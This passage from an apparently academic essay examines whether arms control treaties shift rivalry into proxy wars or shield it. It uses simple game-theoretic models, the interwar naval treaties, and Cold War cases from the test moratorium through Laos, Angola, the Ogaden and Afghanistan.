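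Some agreements may even have the opposite effect. Kroenig and Trager's most detailed measure of stability rises with the size of the arsenals and reaches its maximum only when both sides have at least 10,000 warheads. A treaty that cut both arsenals below that level would reduce stability on this measure. They particularly worry that deep reductions could leave one state believing it had a first-strike capability. By the logic of their model, such a treaty would reduce conventional conflict because it would make nuclear war more plausible.

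If the chance of escalation depends partly on leaders' perceptions, as Kapur holds, signing an arms agreement at a summit might reassure them even if every missile stayed in place. Measures based on missile ranges and warhead counts would miss that effect.

The more direct approach is to use the agreement itself as the explanatory variable. Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) is a related example, but it covers the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, a different outcome from proxy war. Most members of that regime have also promised never to build weapons they don't have, whereas rivals in an arms agreement limit weapons they already have.

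A test of whether arms limits affect peripheral conflict would compare the same pair of rivals before, during and after a limit, and compare them with similar rivals that had none. Its outcome measure would need to include proxy wars and covert action, as Atwell and Logan's does. The hardest problem would be the timing of agreements, because governments sign when relations are improving or just after a crisis has frightened them, as Washington and Moscow did in the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Peripheral conflict may therefore change around the date of signature for reasons unrelated to the agreement's terms.

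## How a limit on one activity changes behaviour in others: models and the naval treaties

In the models of nuclear stability, the amount of lower-level fighting depends on how likely a nuclear war seems. An agreement can also shift rivalry to other areas without changing anyone's fears. A navy that is barred from building more battleships still has a rival, and it will probably use its shipyards, engineers and budget for something else. Economists have studied such shifts, mostly among employees and firms, and much of their reasoning applies to arms limits. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 are a historical test, because they limited battleships for about fifteen years but did not limit the number of cruisers for the first eight.

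### A contest in two domains

Suppose two equal rivals compete in a core domain, where the prize is worth 3, and in a peripheral domain, where it is worth 1. Each side's share of a prize equals its share of the total effort in that domain. Its payoff is the total value it wins minus half the square of its total effort across both domains. The numbers are illustrative.

If a side spends x on the core and y on the periphery while its rival spends X and Y, its payoff is:

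3·x/(x + X) + y/(y + Y) − (x + y)²/2

Each side adds effort in a domain until the last unit costs as much as it gains. If two equal rivals each put x into the core and y into the periphery, an extra unit of effort gains 3/(4x) in the core and 1/(4y) in the periphery, and costs x + y in either. The gain equals the cost in both domains only when x is 0.75 and y is 0.25. Each side's total effort is then 1, and it wins half of each prize, as it would have if both had made far less effort. Its payoff after costs is 1.5.

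If an agreement caps core effort at 0.25, both sides stop at the cap because they would like to exert more. Their total effort is lower, which makes the next unit of peripheral effort less burdensome, so they expand peripheral effort, y, until 1/(4y) equals 0.25 + y, when y is about 0.39. Peripheral effort has risen by more than half, but total effort has fallen from 1 to 0.64 and each side now keeps about 1.8. The rivals gain from the agreement despite the displacement, but the people who live where the peripheral contest takes place may not.

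About 28% of the effort that left the core has reappeared in the periphery. That share depends on how the rivals pay for their effort:

| How each side pays | Peripheral effort before and after the cap | Total effort before and after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A separate cost for each domain (half the square of the effort there) | 0.50, then 0.50 | 1.37, then 0.75 |
| One cost that rises with total effort | 0.25, then 0.39 | 1.00, then 0.64 |
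| A fixed budget of 1, which it always spends in full | 0.25, then 0.75 | 1.00, then 1.00 |

When the activities have separate costs, capping one does not change the others. This could describe a state whose missile factories and intelligence service draw on different money and different people. The fixed-budget case is closer to a navy that has won a guaranteed sum from its parliament and will spend it on whatever the treaty allows.

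Effort can also shift without a shared budget if the peripheral activity serves the same aim as the limited one. Suppose costs are separate, but a cap on battleships makes cruisers more useful and so doubles the peripheral prize to 2. Peripheral effort then rises from 0.5 to 0.71. Displacement therefore requires either a shared budget or an aim that both activities can serve. If the peripheral activity mainly supports the core one, as escorts support a battle fleet, a cap on the core activity should reduce both.

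In a 1991 article on employees who have several tasks, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that when effort on one task makes effort on another harder, a strong reward for the task an employer can measure draws effort away from the tasks it can't. Their best-known example is a teacher paid by pupils' test scores, who may neglect whatever the tests leave out. A cap on a measurable weapon has the opposite effect, freeing effort for activities that are harder to measure. The comparison is limited because an employer usually wants more of the neglected task and can rewrite the contract, while arms rivals usually want less of each other's peripheral activity and have no employer over them.

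The rivals in the example are also equally good at everything. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, alongside disarmament and stability, among the reasons governments negotiate limits. A state may propose a cap on the core partly to displace competition into the periphery, where it expects to do better.

### When the threat to leave is not believed

Unlike displacement, which depends on spare capacity, shielding depends on what a party can do without being punished. Suppose an arms agreement is worth 5 to each side in every period it lasts. One side can also arm rebels against the other, gaining 3 per period while the other loses 4.

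The victim might threaten to leave the agreement unless the offender stops. This tactic, called linkage, makes cooperation in one domain conditional on conduct in another. If the offender believed the threat, it would not arm the rebels, since it would lose 5 to gain 3.

| Outcome in one period | Offender | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement holds, no offence | 5 | 5 |
| Agreement holds, victim tolerates the offence | 8 | 1 |
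| Victim leaves, offence continues | 3 | −4 |
| Agreement holds, victim uses a separate punishment | 4 | −1 |

Once the rebels have their weapons, however, the victim gets 1 if it tolerates the offence and −4 if it leaves the agreement. Even if leaving ended the offence at once, the victim would get only 0. The offender can work out in advance that the victim will prefer to tolerate the offence, so the threat to leave does not deter it. If the agreement were worth only 3 to the victim, tolerating the offence would leave it with −1, and leaving might be the better choice. A state that values an agreement more is therefore easier to exploit under it.

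A punishment separate from the agreement changes the result. Suppose the victim can impose sanctions, or arm the offender's own rebels, so that the victim loses 2 and the offender loses 4. The offender now gets 4 a period if it continues and 5 if it stops, so it should stop. The threat is believable because the victim gains by carrying it out: it loses 2 for one period, then avoids losing 4 in every quiet period that follows. Suspending the agreement for a period could also work, but the victim would lose 5 instead of 2, and a suspended treaty may be hard to revive.

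The offender must lose more from the punishment than the 3 it gains, or the offence is still worthwhile. The offender may also hold out, since it loses only 1 in each period of defiance while the victim loses 2, and the victim may give up first. The victim can punish the offence without ending the agreement, just as the offender could commit it without ending the agreement, because the offender also values the agreement at 5 and will not leave over a punishment in which it loses 4. An agreement could therefore survive two proxy wars, one sponsored by each side.

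Critics of arms control make a similar argument about cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) contends that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This is shielding within the core domain. Offences that the agreement never covered should be even easier to overlook, because the victim has no broken promise to point to.

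### Rivals who meet in several places

Economists who study cartels were more hopeful about linkage. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) asked whether firms that compete in several markets can collude more easily than firms that meet in only one. As Neubauer (1999) explains their result, a firm that cheats in one market may face retaliation in all of them, so firms can use spare enforcement power from one market to sustain collusion in another.

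Suppose again that there are two domains. In the core, a state could gain 2 by cheating but would lose 5 in future cooperation, so cooperation holds with 3 to spare. In the periphery, it could gain 3 by breaking an informal understanding and would lose only 1, so that understanding would fail if it stood alone. If a breach in either domain ended cooperation in both, the state's best way to cheat would be in both at once, but it would gain 5 and lose 6, so it would do better to cooperate in both.

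Pooling doesn't help when the firms and the markets are identical, because no market then has spare enforcement power. Neubauer adds that where firms' costs differ, contact across markets allows "spheres of influence" to develop. Between states, this would mean that each side leaves the other's region alone. Spagnolo's *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* (1999) considers firms for which a loss in one market hurts more when they are also losing elsewhere. For such firms, contact helps collusion more generally. Governments may be similar if they could survive a failed treaty or a defeat abroad, but not both.

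The cartel's threat is believable because, after a breach, each firm expects the other to cut its prices, and a firm that kept its own prices high would only lose customers. James Fearon's model in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* similarly treats the enforcement of treaties as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If each state expects the other to rearm after an offence, each will rearm, so the threat to leave the agreement becomes believable. But both know they would gain by restoring the agreement the next day, which weakens the threat. Whether an agreement discourages peripheral conflict or shields it depends partly on how the parties expect an offence to affect the agreement.

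In Fearon's model, states first bargain over which deal to make and then have to enforce it. The longer they expect a deal to last, the easier it is to enforce, but the more reason each state has to hold out for better terms. Extending an arms treaty to cover proxies would give states more terms to hold out over.

Linkage also exposes the agreement to mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each period that a proxy attacks without orders, and the victim cannot tell whether its rival was responsible. If every attack ended the agreement, it would last ten periods on average, even if both governments wanted to keep it.

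### Why agreements seldom cover proxies

Rivals could try to limit proxy wars directly instead of linking them to an arms agreement. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* describes funding, harbouring and sponsoring rebels as one of the most common strategies states use against their international enemies, so demand for such limits should be high.

*The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining* (Schultz, 2010) explains why agreements on rebel support are hard to reach. Because both states lose something by fighting, they can generally find a compromise that both prefer to conflict. But the state sponsoring the rebels can break the deal alone and in secret, so the other state has little reason to trust its promise and may fight even though a better outcome was available. Schultz finds that militarised disputes between two states are substantially more likely when one supports rebels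 against the other, though existing hostility may explain part of the increase.

Secrecy alone can't be the full explanation, as Coe and Vaynman point out, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. In their model, one state may arm secretly, and the other offers it concessions for as long as it does not. The state that could arm will comply if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

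Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance of detecting one that has not yet succeeded, and k is the programme's cost. G is what success would be worth compared with the punishment for cheating, S is the surplus the deal creates, and δ is the weight the state gives to the next period. The left side is what the state risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

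For example, if S is 1, G is 5, k is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, a 9% chance of detection per period is enough to deter cheating with a weapon that takes a long time to build (λ = 0.05). The chance must be at least 86% if a state can produce the weapon quickly (λ = 0.2).

Spies and satellites may be enough to reach the 9% needed for the slow weapon. Reaching the 86% needed for the fast one would probably take inspectors, who would also see other things. Suppose that beyond 60% they would learn so much about the inspected state's defences that their own government would do better to attack, or to build up its forces, than to keep the deal. A treaty is then possible for the slow weapon, but no level of inspection will work for the fast one. If inspection revealed nothing else of military use, a deal would always be possible in this model.

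Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The office that hid Iraq's banned weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA, which was working with his domestic opponents, had penetrated inspection teams. Saddam obstructed inspections even after suspending the weapons programmes, and American officials took this as proof that he had something to hide. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles avoided this problem by using a sensor at a Soviet factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

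A similar sensor for detecting rebel support is hard to imagine. Inspectors would need access to border camps, smuggling routes and intelligence officers, all of which the victim would like to locate and attack. A sponsor can also resume deliveries within weeks, so detection would have to be fast and reliable. A limit on proxy support therefore seems both hard to verify and dangerous for the sponsor to accept.

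According to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between rivals possible. A new leader may also change policy towards proxies, which is another reason for researchers not to assume that an agreement caused the changes in proxy conflict that followed its signature.

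### The battleship limits of 1922

Large warships were almost ideal for a treaty to limit. They took years to build, usually in the open, and the American view was that a capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) was "easy to count and difficult to hide". Armies and air forces were much harder to limit, because conscripts and civil aircraft could quickly become soldiers and bombers. Coe and Vaynman show that Britain resisted the inspections such limits required, partly because it did not want France to find out that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low.

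Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, gives the proposal that the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, sprang on the Washington conference in November 1921:

| Hughes's proposal | Capital ships to keep | Capital ships to scrap or cancel |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 (501,000 tons) | 30 (846,000 tons) |
| Britain | 22 (604,000 tons) | 23 (583,000 tons) |
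| Japan | 10 (300,000 tons) | 25 |

The treaty of February 1922 followed these figures closely, although it let Britain and the United States each complete two new ships in place of older ones. It stopped most other construction of capital ships for ten years. For later replacements it set ceilings of 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

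The conference also used linkage. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60% in return for a ban on new naval bases in much of the western Pacific. Neither concession would have been easy to obtain alone.

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It only limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the U.S. Navy's historical office. This left room to build more of these ships, much as the 1972 freeze on missile launchers left room for more warheads.

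Britain and France had their own reasons to resist limits on smaller ships. According to Hall, Britain argued that its cruiser needs depended on its trade routes and empire, not on the size of other navies. France wanted to stay ahead of Italy in the smaller classes. Nobody was yet competing in cruisers, since most navies had too many small ships left over from the war, so the negotiators had little reason to endanger the agreement on battleships by trying to limit them. Difficulty of monitoring does not explain the gap, because the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new submarine "from one source or another", and a cruiser is much larger and harder to hide.

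### Did rivalry move to cruisers?

*Treaty Cruiser*, an entry on the military reference site GlobalSecurity, dates the start of the contest to a Japanese building programme announced in 1922 and concludes that the treaty had replaced one arms race with another. Hall takes a similar view of the Anglo-American rivalry. He writes that because battleships and aircraft carriers were limited, the American challenge to Britain had to come from smaller ships, especially cruisers.

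| | All cruisers in 1926, built and building | New 10,000-ton cruisers in 1926, building or planned | Cruiser limit in the 1930 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 63 (380,670 tons) | 13 | 339,000 tons |
| United States | 40 (334,560 tons) | 8 | 323,500 tons |
| Japan | 43 (289,701 tons) | 10 | 208,850 tons |

Ship design is the best evidence of displacement. Hall finds that the treaty almost entirely determined the design of the heavy cruiser of the 1920s, which was made as powerful as possible without falling under the rules for capital ships. Britain had a use for many cruisers of about 6,000 tons with six-inch guns, and argued for that type at the 1927 Geneva conference. But between 1922 and 1927 it laid down thirteen cruisers of 10,000 tons and one of 8,300, all designed for eight-inch guns.

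The evidence on cruiser numbers is weaker. The United States had built no cruisers during the war, so it would probably have wanted modern ones with or without a treaty. In 1927 the Admiralty said Britain needed 70 cruisers, 45 of them to protect trade. It assumed that twelve of the 45 would be in port at any time and that the rest could cover 80,000 miles of sea routes at roughly one ship per 2,500 miles. That calculation did not depend on battleships. Hall doubts that the need was real, because submarines had come far closer than surface raiders to starving Britain in the war, but the Admiralty was sincere enough about the demand that it wrecked the 1927 conference.

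The other 25 cruisers were to serve with the battle fleet, five for every three battleships. Under that ratio, a treaty that shrank the battle fleet also reduced the need for cruisers, so part of the British cruiser force complemented the limited ships rather than substituting for them.

Even if the treaty caused all the new heavy cruisers, they replaced only a fraction of the tonnage it removed. The 31 ships in the table came to at most 310,000 tons, while Hughes had asked Britain and the United States alone to give up about 1.43 million tons. Much of the scrapped tonnage was obsolete, so this comparison overstates the treaty's effect. But the United States had offered to abandon fifteen capital ships under construction, each several times the size of a cruiser, and by 1926 it had only eight heavy cruisers under construction or authorised. This looks more like the shared-cost row of the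 two-domain example than the fixed-budget row.

### Spending, and the London extension

Total spending did fall, at least in Britain, but most of the fall came before Britain signed the Washington treaty. Hall puts net British naval expenditure at £334 million in 1918–19. Parliament approved £157 million for the following year and £84 million for each of the next two, about a quarter of the 1918–19 figure.

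Navies were also under economic pressure to spend less. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that British output shrank by 9.7% in 1921 and that the government faced intense demands to cut spending. Japanese moderates accepted limits because a naval race would have burdened the economy, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* (Hone and Mandeles, 1987) attributes both the smaller budgets and the treaties to a postwar reaction to spending on armaments.

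The saving from the treaty itself came from ships that were never built. Before the conference, the Admiralty had wanted eight new capital ships over two years for £84 million, as much as the whole navy then cost in a year. The treaty let Britain complete two. Cruiser building did not make up the difference. Hall describes a "trickle" of British naval orders through the 1920s, and says that some private yards turned to merchant ships, others closed, and only one company was left to supply guns and armour.

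The first attempt to extend the limits failed at Geneva in 1927. The American delegation proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and Britain, while British figures ranged from 462,000 to 596,000 tons. Hall judged that by 1929 the two countries were on the brink of a cruiser race.

They settled the next year in London. The 1930 agreement, described in EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, covered cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It divided cruisers into heavy and light, which suited the navies' different needs. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and Britain received the largest allowance of light cruisers. France and Italy were not bound by the limits on these smaller classes.

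The new limits were loose for Britain and the United States. Hall finds that for four years both kept their smaller ships at about the level they had before the treaty, well below the maximum. Limits that high should push little competition into other areas, though Hall credits them with preventing the cruiser race that had seemed imminent. The limits were much tighter for Japan, which was already at or near them in every class. The Japanese government had to promise its navy more money in return for accepting the treaty. If the navy spent that money on things the treaty didn't limit, the bargain that secured ratification also shifted spending into unregulated areas.

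Displacement can also help the side that accepts a limit. Britain and Germany signed a separate naval agreement in 1935, which limited the German fleet to a size Britain did not fear. Hall thinks it entirely possible that without this agreement Britain would have spent some of its 1936–1939 air rearmament money on more battleships, with possibly disastrous results in 1940. But he can't prove that the Treasury would have given the Admiralty that money.

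The treaty limits on numbers of ships expired at the end of 1936. Navies went back to building battleships, and Japan turned to a class of 66,000 tons, nearly twice the old maximum. If the limits had shifted effort from battleships to cruisers, a return to battleships would be expected once they expired. But the powers were by then rearming on land, at sea and in the air, and would very likely have wanted more battleships regardless of what they had been doing with cruisers. Hall concludes that the system's collapse exposed the weakness of limits that covered neither every region nor every type of weapon. Wider limits would still have depended on governments wanting them, and by Hall's own account most of the powers no longer did by 1935.

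## Superpower agreements and wars through third parties, 1958 to 1991

When treaties limited battleships, the naval powers responded mainly by building other kinds of ships. Critics of Cold War arms control made a more serious charge, that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles while Laotians, Angolans, Somalis and Afghans died in wars fought with weapons the two countries supplied. Parts of both countries' archives are now open, so historians can check what officials were thinking when they intervened, as well as the timing.

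### The test moratorium, 1958–1961

On 22 August 1958 Eisenhower offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) recounts that all three countries carried out last-minute tests during September and October. The Soviet Union continued testing slightly longer, and a week into the talks Eisenhower complained publicly in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958).

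No treaty or inspection system backed the nuclear test moratorium, and by late 1959 the parties' commitments differed. The United States and Britain had extended theirs to the end of the year. The Soviet Union, according to Time, had promised not to resume testing until another country did. Eisenhower (1959) then let the American commitment lapse, saying in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States was free to test but would give notice first. American restraint was voluntary for the moratorium's remaining twenty months. Eisenhower's secretary of state, Christian Herter, had privately suggested thinking of the moratorium as continuing "on a week-to-week basis", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*.

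These were also some of the worst years of the Cold War. Khrushchev issued an ultimatum over West Berlin less than a month after the Geneva talks opened. The superpowers backed opposing sides in the Congo and Laos in 1960, and in April 1961 the United States landed an army of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. From the timing alone, the rivalry appears to have moved from nuclear testing to other areas.

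The motives don't fit that reading. Zubok (1993), in *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)*, found in Soviet archives that Khrushchev's first priority was a German peace settlement, which he pursued alongside détente with the United States, the alliance with China, and support for "national liberation" movements. In 1957 West German leaders had told the Soviet ambassador that they were about to adopt a programme of nuclear armament, and skilled workers were leaving East Germany through Berlin in growing numbers. Both problems began before the moratorium. The Congo crisis followed Belgium's hurried departure, and the Cuban crisis followed a revolution that neither superpower had planned. Zubok warns that the most important Soviet records, including the Politburo minutes, were still closed to him, so his account of Khrushchev's thinking is incomplete.

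The evidence that peripheral conflicts damaged the moratorium is stronger. By spring 1960 the Geneva negotiators had agreed on the outline of a ban on all tests except small underground ones. They left the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small tests to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Burr and Montford conclude that the incident ended the chance of a deal in Paris, even though the existing moratorium did not cover these secret flights.

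The conflict in the Congo indirectly hurt the prospects for a test ban. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961) is the Soviet account of a meeting on 26 July 1961 with Kennedy's disarmament adviser. When McCloy suggested that Chinese pressure had turned Moscow against a test ban, Khrushchev denied it and said the reason was the Congo. United Nations officials there had closed the capital's airport and radio station when Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister Moscow supported, needed both. Khrushchev concluded that he could not trust any supposedly neutral official to run inspections on Soviet soil. He wanted a "troika" of one Western, one communist and one neutral administrator instead, which the United States rejected because it would have given Moscow a veto.

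Khrushchev had good reason to blame the Congo whether or not it was the real cause, since admitting Chinese pressure would have been humiliating. American analysts thought China had almost certainly pressed him. He also disliked inspection for reasons unrelated to Africa. In his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, he wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The Congo probably hardened a position he already held.

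The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), Khrushchev told Nehru, the Indian prime minister, five days later that this was "a decision made under duress", because the West had answered his proposal for a German peace treaty with threats of war. American analysts partly agreed in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961). They dated the decision to late July and gave Western firmness over Berlin a major role, but also listed growing technical reasons to test, of which missile defence was probably the most urgent. No new design could enter service within months, so tests could influence the Berlin crisis only as a show of strength.

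The dates weaken Khrushchev's explanation. He told McCloy on 26 July that he had so far resisted the pressure to test. But the physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev had told Soviet weapons scientists on 10 July that tests would resume that autumn. If Sakharov was right, Khrushchev had made up his mind before Kennedy announced a military build-up over Berlin on 25 July, and he misled McCloy the next day. According to the American estimate, contingency preparations at the test sites had also been under way for many months. The Berlin crisis may have determined when the tests resumed, but the weapons designers would probably have got them anyway.

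The Soviet tests were a mild breakout from the moratorium. Kennedy followed with underground tests within weeks, but waited until spring 1962 to test in the atmosphere. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, compared with 231 atmospheric tests by three countries in the six years to 1958. The moratorium had only postponed some of this work. Eisenhower had promised to keep weapons research going in the laboratories, and Khrushchev complained to McCloy that his designers had accumulated inventions they wanted to try. This was a minor displacement of work from the test site to the laboratory. Common cause is the best-fitting explanation for the Berlin, Congo and Cuban crises.

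### Laos and the uses of pretending

In July 1962 fourteen governments, including both superpowers, China and North Vietnam, signed a declaration that made Laos neutral and required all foreign military personnel to leave. A year earlier Khrushchev had told McCloy, "We don't need Laos", and Kennedy had come to much the same view.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Barrel Roll*, the American military mission of about 750 people left Laos promptly. North Vietnam had 7,000 troops there, of whom no more than 40 ever went home. Kennedy chose covert measures over open confrontation. The United States kept supplying an irregular force of about 17,000 hill people, at first on a reduced scale and only for defence. *Supporting the "Secret War"* (Leary, 1999) calls the resulting operation, which lasted more than thirteen years, the CIA's largest paramilitary operation up to the time of writing.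 By 1970 Nixon was putting the number of North Vietnamese troops in Laos at 67,000. By the ceasefire of 1973, American aircraft had dropped almost 2.1 million tons of bombs on the country, which Country Studies, a reference series on individual countries, compares to the total they dropped in the Second World War. Most fell on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south.

North Vietnam plainly broke the agreement, but whether the United States did is disputed. Country Studies' *The Secret War* argues that it technically did not, because it formed no alliance with Laos, built no bases there and sent no ground troops, while civilian companies chartered by the Laotian government flew the supplies. But the 1962 protocol also banned foreign military personnel, and American military pilots directed air strikes over Laos in civilian clothes. The Pentagon deleted their names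 from its rosters, which suggests it was not confident that they were allowed to be there.

Each side knew roughly what the other was doing, and neither renounced the agreement. Hanoi maintained that the war in South Vietnam was a southern uprising. Admitting to a supply line through Laos would have contradicted that claim and given Washington a justification for sending an army to cut it. For the United States, an open war in Laos would have meant fighting in a landlocked country next to China and would have brought down the neutralist government of Souvanna Phouma, which Moscow still recognised. As long as nobody renounced the accord, the Soviet Union did not have to choose publicly between the agreement it had sponsored and its North Vietnamese ally.

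The political scientist Austin Carson explains this kind of behaviour in *Secret Wars* (2018). When a state intervenes covertly, its main rival's intelligence services usually find out soon. The rival can then expose the intervention or keep quiet. Exposure would embarrass the intervening state, but it would also put that state's prestige at stake, making it harder to back down, and lead the rival's own public and hawks to demand retaliation. If both governments fear a larger war, the rival often helps to keep the secret. Carson calls this tacit collusion, in which the two sides hide the fighting from everyone else without negotiating an agreement to do so.

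His clearest case is the air war over Korea, where Soviet pilots began flying combat missions in November 1950. Moscow kept them away from the sea and from territory held by United Nations forces to prevent their capture. American listening posts heard them speaking Russian in combat, but American officials did not make this public. Paul Nitze, then head of policy planning at the State Department, later explained that the public would have expected a response, and that officials wanted above all to avoid a wider war with the Soviet Union.

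Moscow and Washington had no arms agreement in 1950, so rivals can collude like this without one. But the 1962 accord gave them something more to protect in Laos, and an official position to maintain in public. Shielding therefore fits the case well, although it is unusual that both sides had an offence to overlook. The accord also led the United States to replace its open advisers with CIA officers and chartered airlines. It is much less likely to have caused the war, because Hanoi needed the trail for its campaign in South Vietnam with or without a declaration on Laos. *Proxy Warfare in Strategic Competition*, a RAND study (Watts, Frederick and colleagues, 2023), uses Laos as an example of spillover from American support for South Vietnam.

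A simpler explanation for some of the secrecy is that it also protected American officials from Congress. Senate hearings in 1969 and a statement by Nixon in March 1970 revealed much of the American role in Laos, and no clash with the Soviet Union followed. By then, fear of escalation was probably no longer the main reason for hiding the war. Collusion may have kept the fighting from spreading between the great powers, but it also made it easier for the United States to bomb Laos for years with little argument at home.

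### The Basic Principles and Angola

Nixon and Brezhnev signed three main agreements at their Moscow summit in May 1972. Two of them, together known as SALT I, limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers. In the third, the Basic Principles of Relations, the two governments promised to avoid military confrontations and agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly" was inconsistent with that aim. This was the nearest the superpowers came to addressing proxy wars in an agreement, but it defined none of its terms and had no means of enforcement.

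The two sides also read it differently. Many Americans took it as a code of conduct for the Third World. In Soviet doctrine, peaceful coexistence applied to relations between states and did not prevent Moscow from helping revolutionary movements, as Brezhnev told a party congress in 1976. The United States sought advantage too. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Kissinger worked hard and successfully to push the Soviet Union out of Middle East diplomacy.

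The summit depended on Soviet tolerance of American conduct in a proxy war. Two weeks before it opened, Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours and stepped up the bombing, and American attacks damaged Soviet merchant ships. Some Soviet leaders wanted to cancel, but Brezhnev received Nixon, largely for the sake of the arms agreements and his policy towards West Germany. This is one of the clearest Cold War examples of shielding, and it benefited the United States.

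Angola was the first big test after the summit. In April 1974 army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship, and the new government decided to give up its African colonies. Three Angolan movements fought over who would rule after independence on 11 November 1975. The Soviet Union and Cuba supported the MPLA. The United States, South Africa and Zaire supported its two rivals, one of which China had also helped. Ford approved a covert CIA programme in July 1975, and South African columns invaded in October. Fidel Castro sent Cuban troops in early November. They numbered about 36,000 by the following spring, and the MPLA won the war.

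Piero Gleijeses, a historian with access to Cuban archives, argues in *Conflicting Missions* (2002) that Castro decided to send troops to Angola without consulting the Soviet leadership, and that Moscow did not help fly them there until January 1976. Odd Arne Westad, who worked in Soviet archives, found that Brezhnev had refused in August 1975 to transport Cuban troops or send Soviet officers with them, partly out of concern for détente. American officials assumed at the time that Castro was acting for Moscow. Kissinger had been certain that Castro was repaying a debt to the Soviets, but conceded in his memoirs that the evidence suggested otherwise.

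Cuba chose which documents Gleijeses could see, and that selection may have shaped his account. Although Cuba took the initiative, the Soviet Union was also involved. It had been arming the MPLA before the Cubans arrived and supplied most of the heavy weapons they fought with. The sequence still matters for the argument about SALT, because Soviet files for August 1975 show that the leadership held back because it valued détente. This dampening effect lasted only a few months.

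Restraint became less attractive to Moscow once South Africa had invaded Angola. Many African governments swung towards the MPLA because its enemies were now allies of the apartheid state. In December the U.S. Senate voted to cut off money for the CIA's programme, a reaction to Vietnam that had little to do with missiles. Moscow could now expect to win at low risk, whatever the state of arms control.

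The vote also left Kissinger without a way to punish the Soviet Union that was separate from the agreement, and separate punishments work best in the linkage model. He had wanted to make the war in Angola itself harder for the Soviet Union. His remaining option was to threaten SALT II, which he valued too much to give up. He went to Moscow for talks on it in January 1976, while Cuban forces were advancing.

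### The Ogaden, Afghanistan and the fate of SALT II

Somalia had been a Soviet client for years when it invaded the Ogaden in July 1977, and the Soviet navy used its port at Berbera. Moscow first tried to mediate between Somalia and the new left-wing government in Ethiopia, then sided with Ethiopia, which had about ten times as many people. Somalia expelled its Soviet advisers in November, and a Soviet airlift to Ethiopia began soon afterwards. More than 10,000 Cuban troops joined the counter-offensive, which drove the Somalis out by March 1978.

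Jackson, a historian of Carter's foreign policy, recounts that Carter wrote to Brezhnev on 25 January to ask for Soviet support for a negotiated settlement and for the immediate recall of Soviet and Cuban forces. He got neither, but Moscow assured Washington that the Ethiopians would stop at the Somali border, and they did. This assurance usefully limited a peripheral war, and the two governments reached it by discussing the war directly.

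The documents differ on Soviet motives in Ethiopia, and none mentions any reassurance from SALT. Brzezinski told Carter that nobody serious could believe Moscow was there to protect its frontiers, and that the Soviets had "a larger design". But the first interpretation he offered was that the leadership was divided, with diplomats pursuing SALT while other parts of the state followed their own policies. If so, the arms talks and the intervention hardly affected each other. The Soviet side complained to Brzezinski that the United States was inflating a "purely local problem", according to a Soviet record of the talk published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Speaking with hindsight after the Soviet collapse, Paul Henze, who had worked on the Horn for Brzezinski, told the National Security Archive that the Soviet leaders may have wanted to distract attention from a failing system at home.

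Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, fifteen months after the Somali retreat. The Ogaden war had weakened support for the treaty in the U.S. Senate, but the invasion of Afghanistan led Carter to ask the Senate in January 1980 to delay ratification. Brzezinski's line about SALT and the sands of the Ogaden is therefore at best half right. Woodroofe asks why détente survived Vietnam but faltered in the Horn. Part of the answer is that Brezhnev could ignore American bombing in 1972 and sign a treaty without anyone's permission, while Carter needed the votes of 67 senators to ratify one.

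The Soviet files on Afghanistan contain some of the best evidence in these cases that arms control restrained intervention. In March 1979, the communist government in Kabul faced a mutiny and asked for Soviet troops, but the Politburo refused. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, argued that sending them would throw away years of work on détente and arms reduction and jeopardise Brezhnev's planned meeting with Carter, where they were to sign SALT II.

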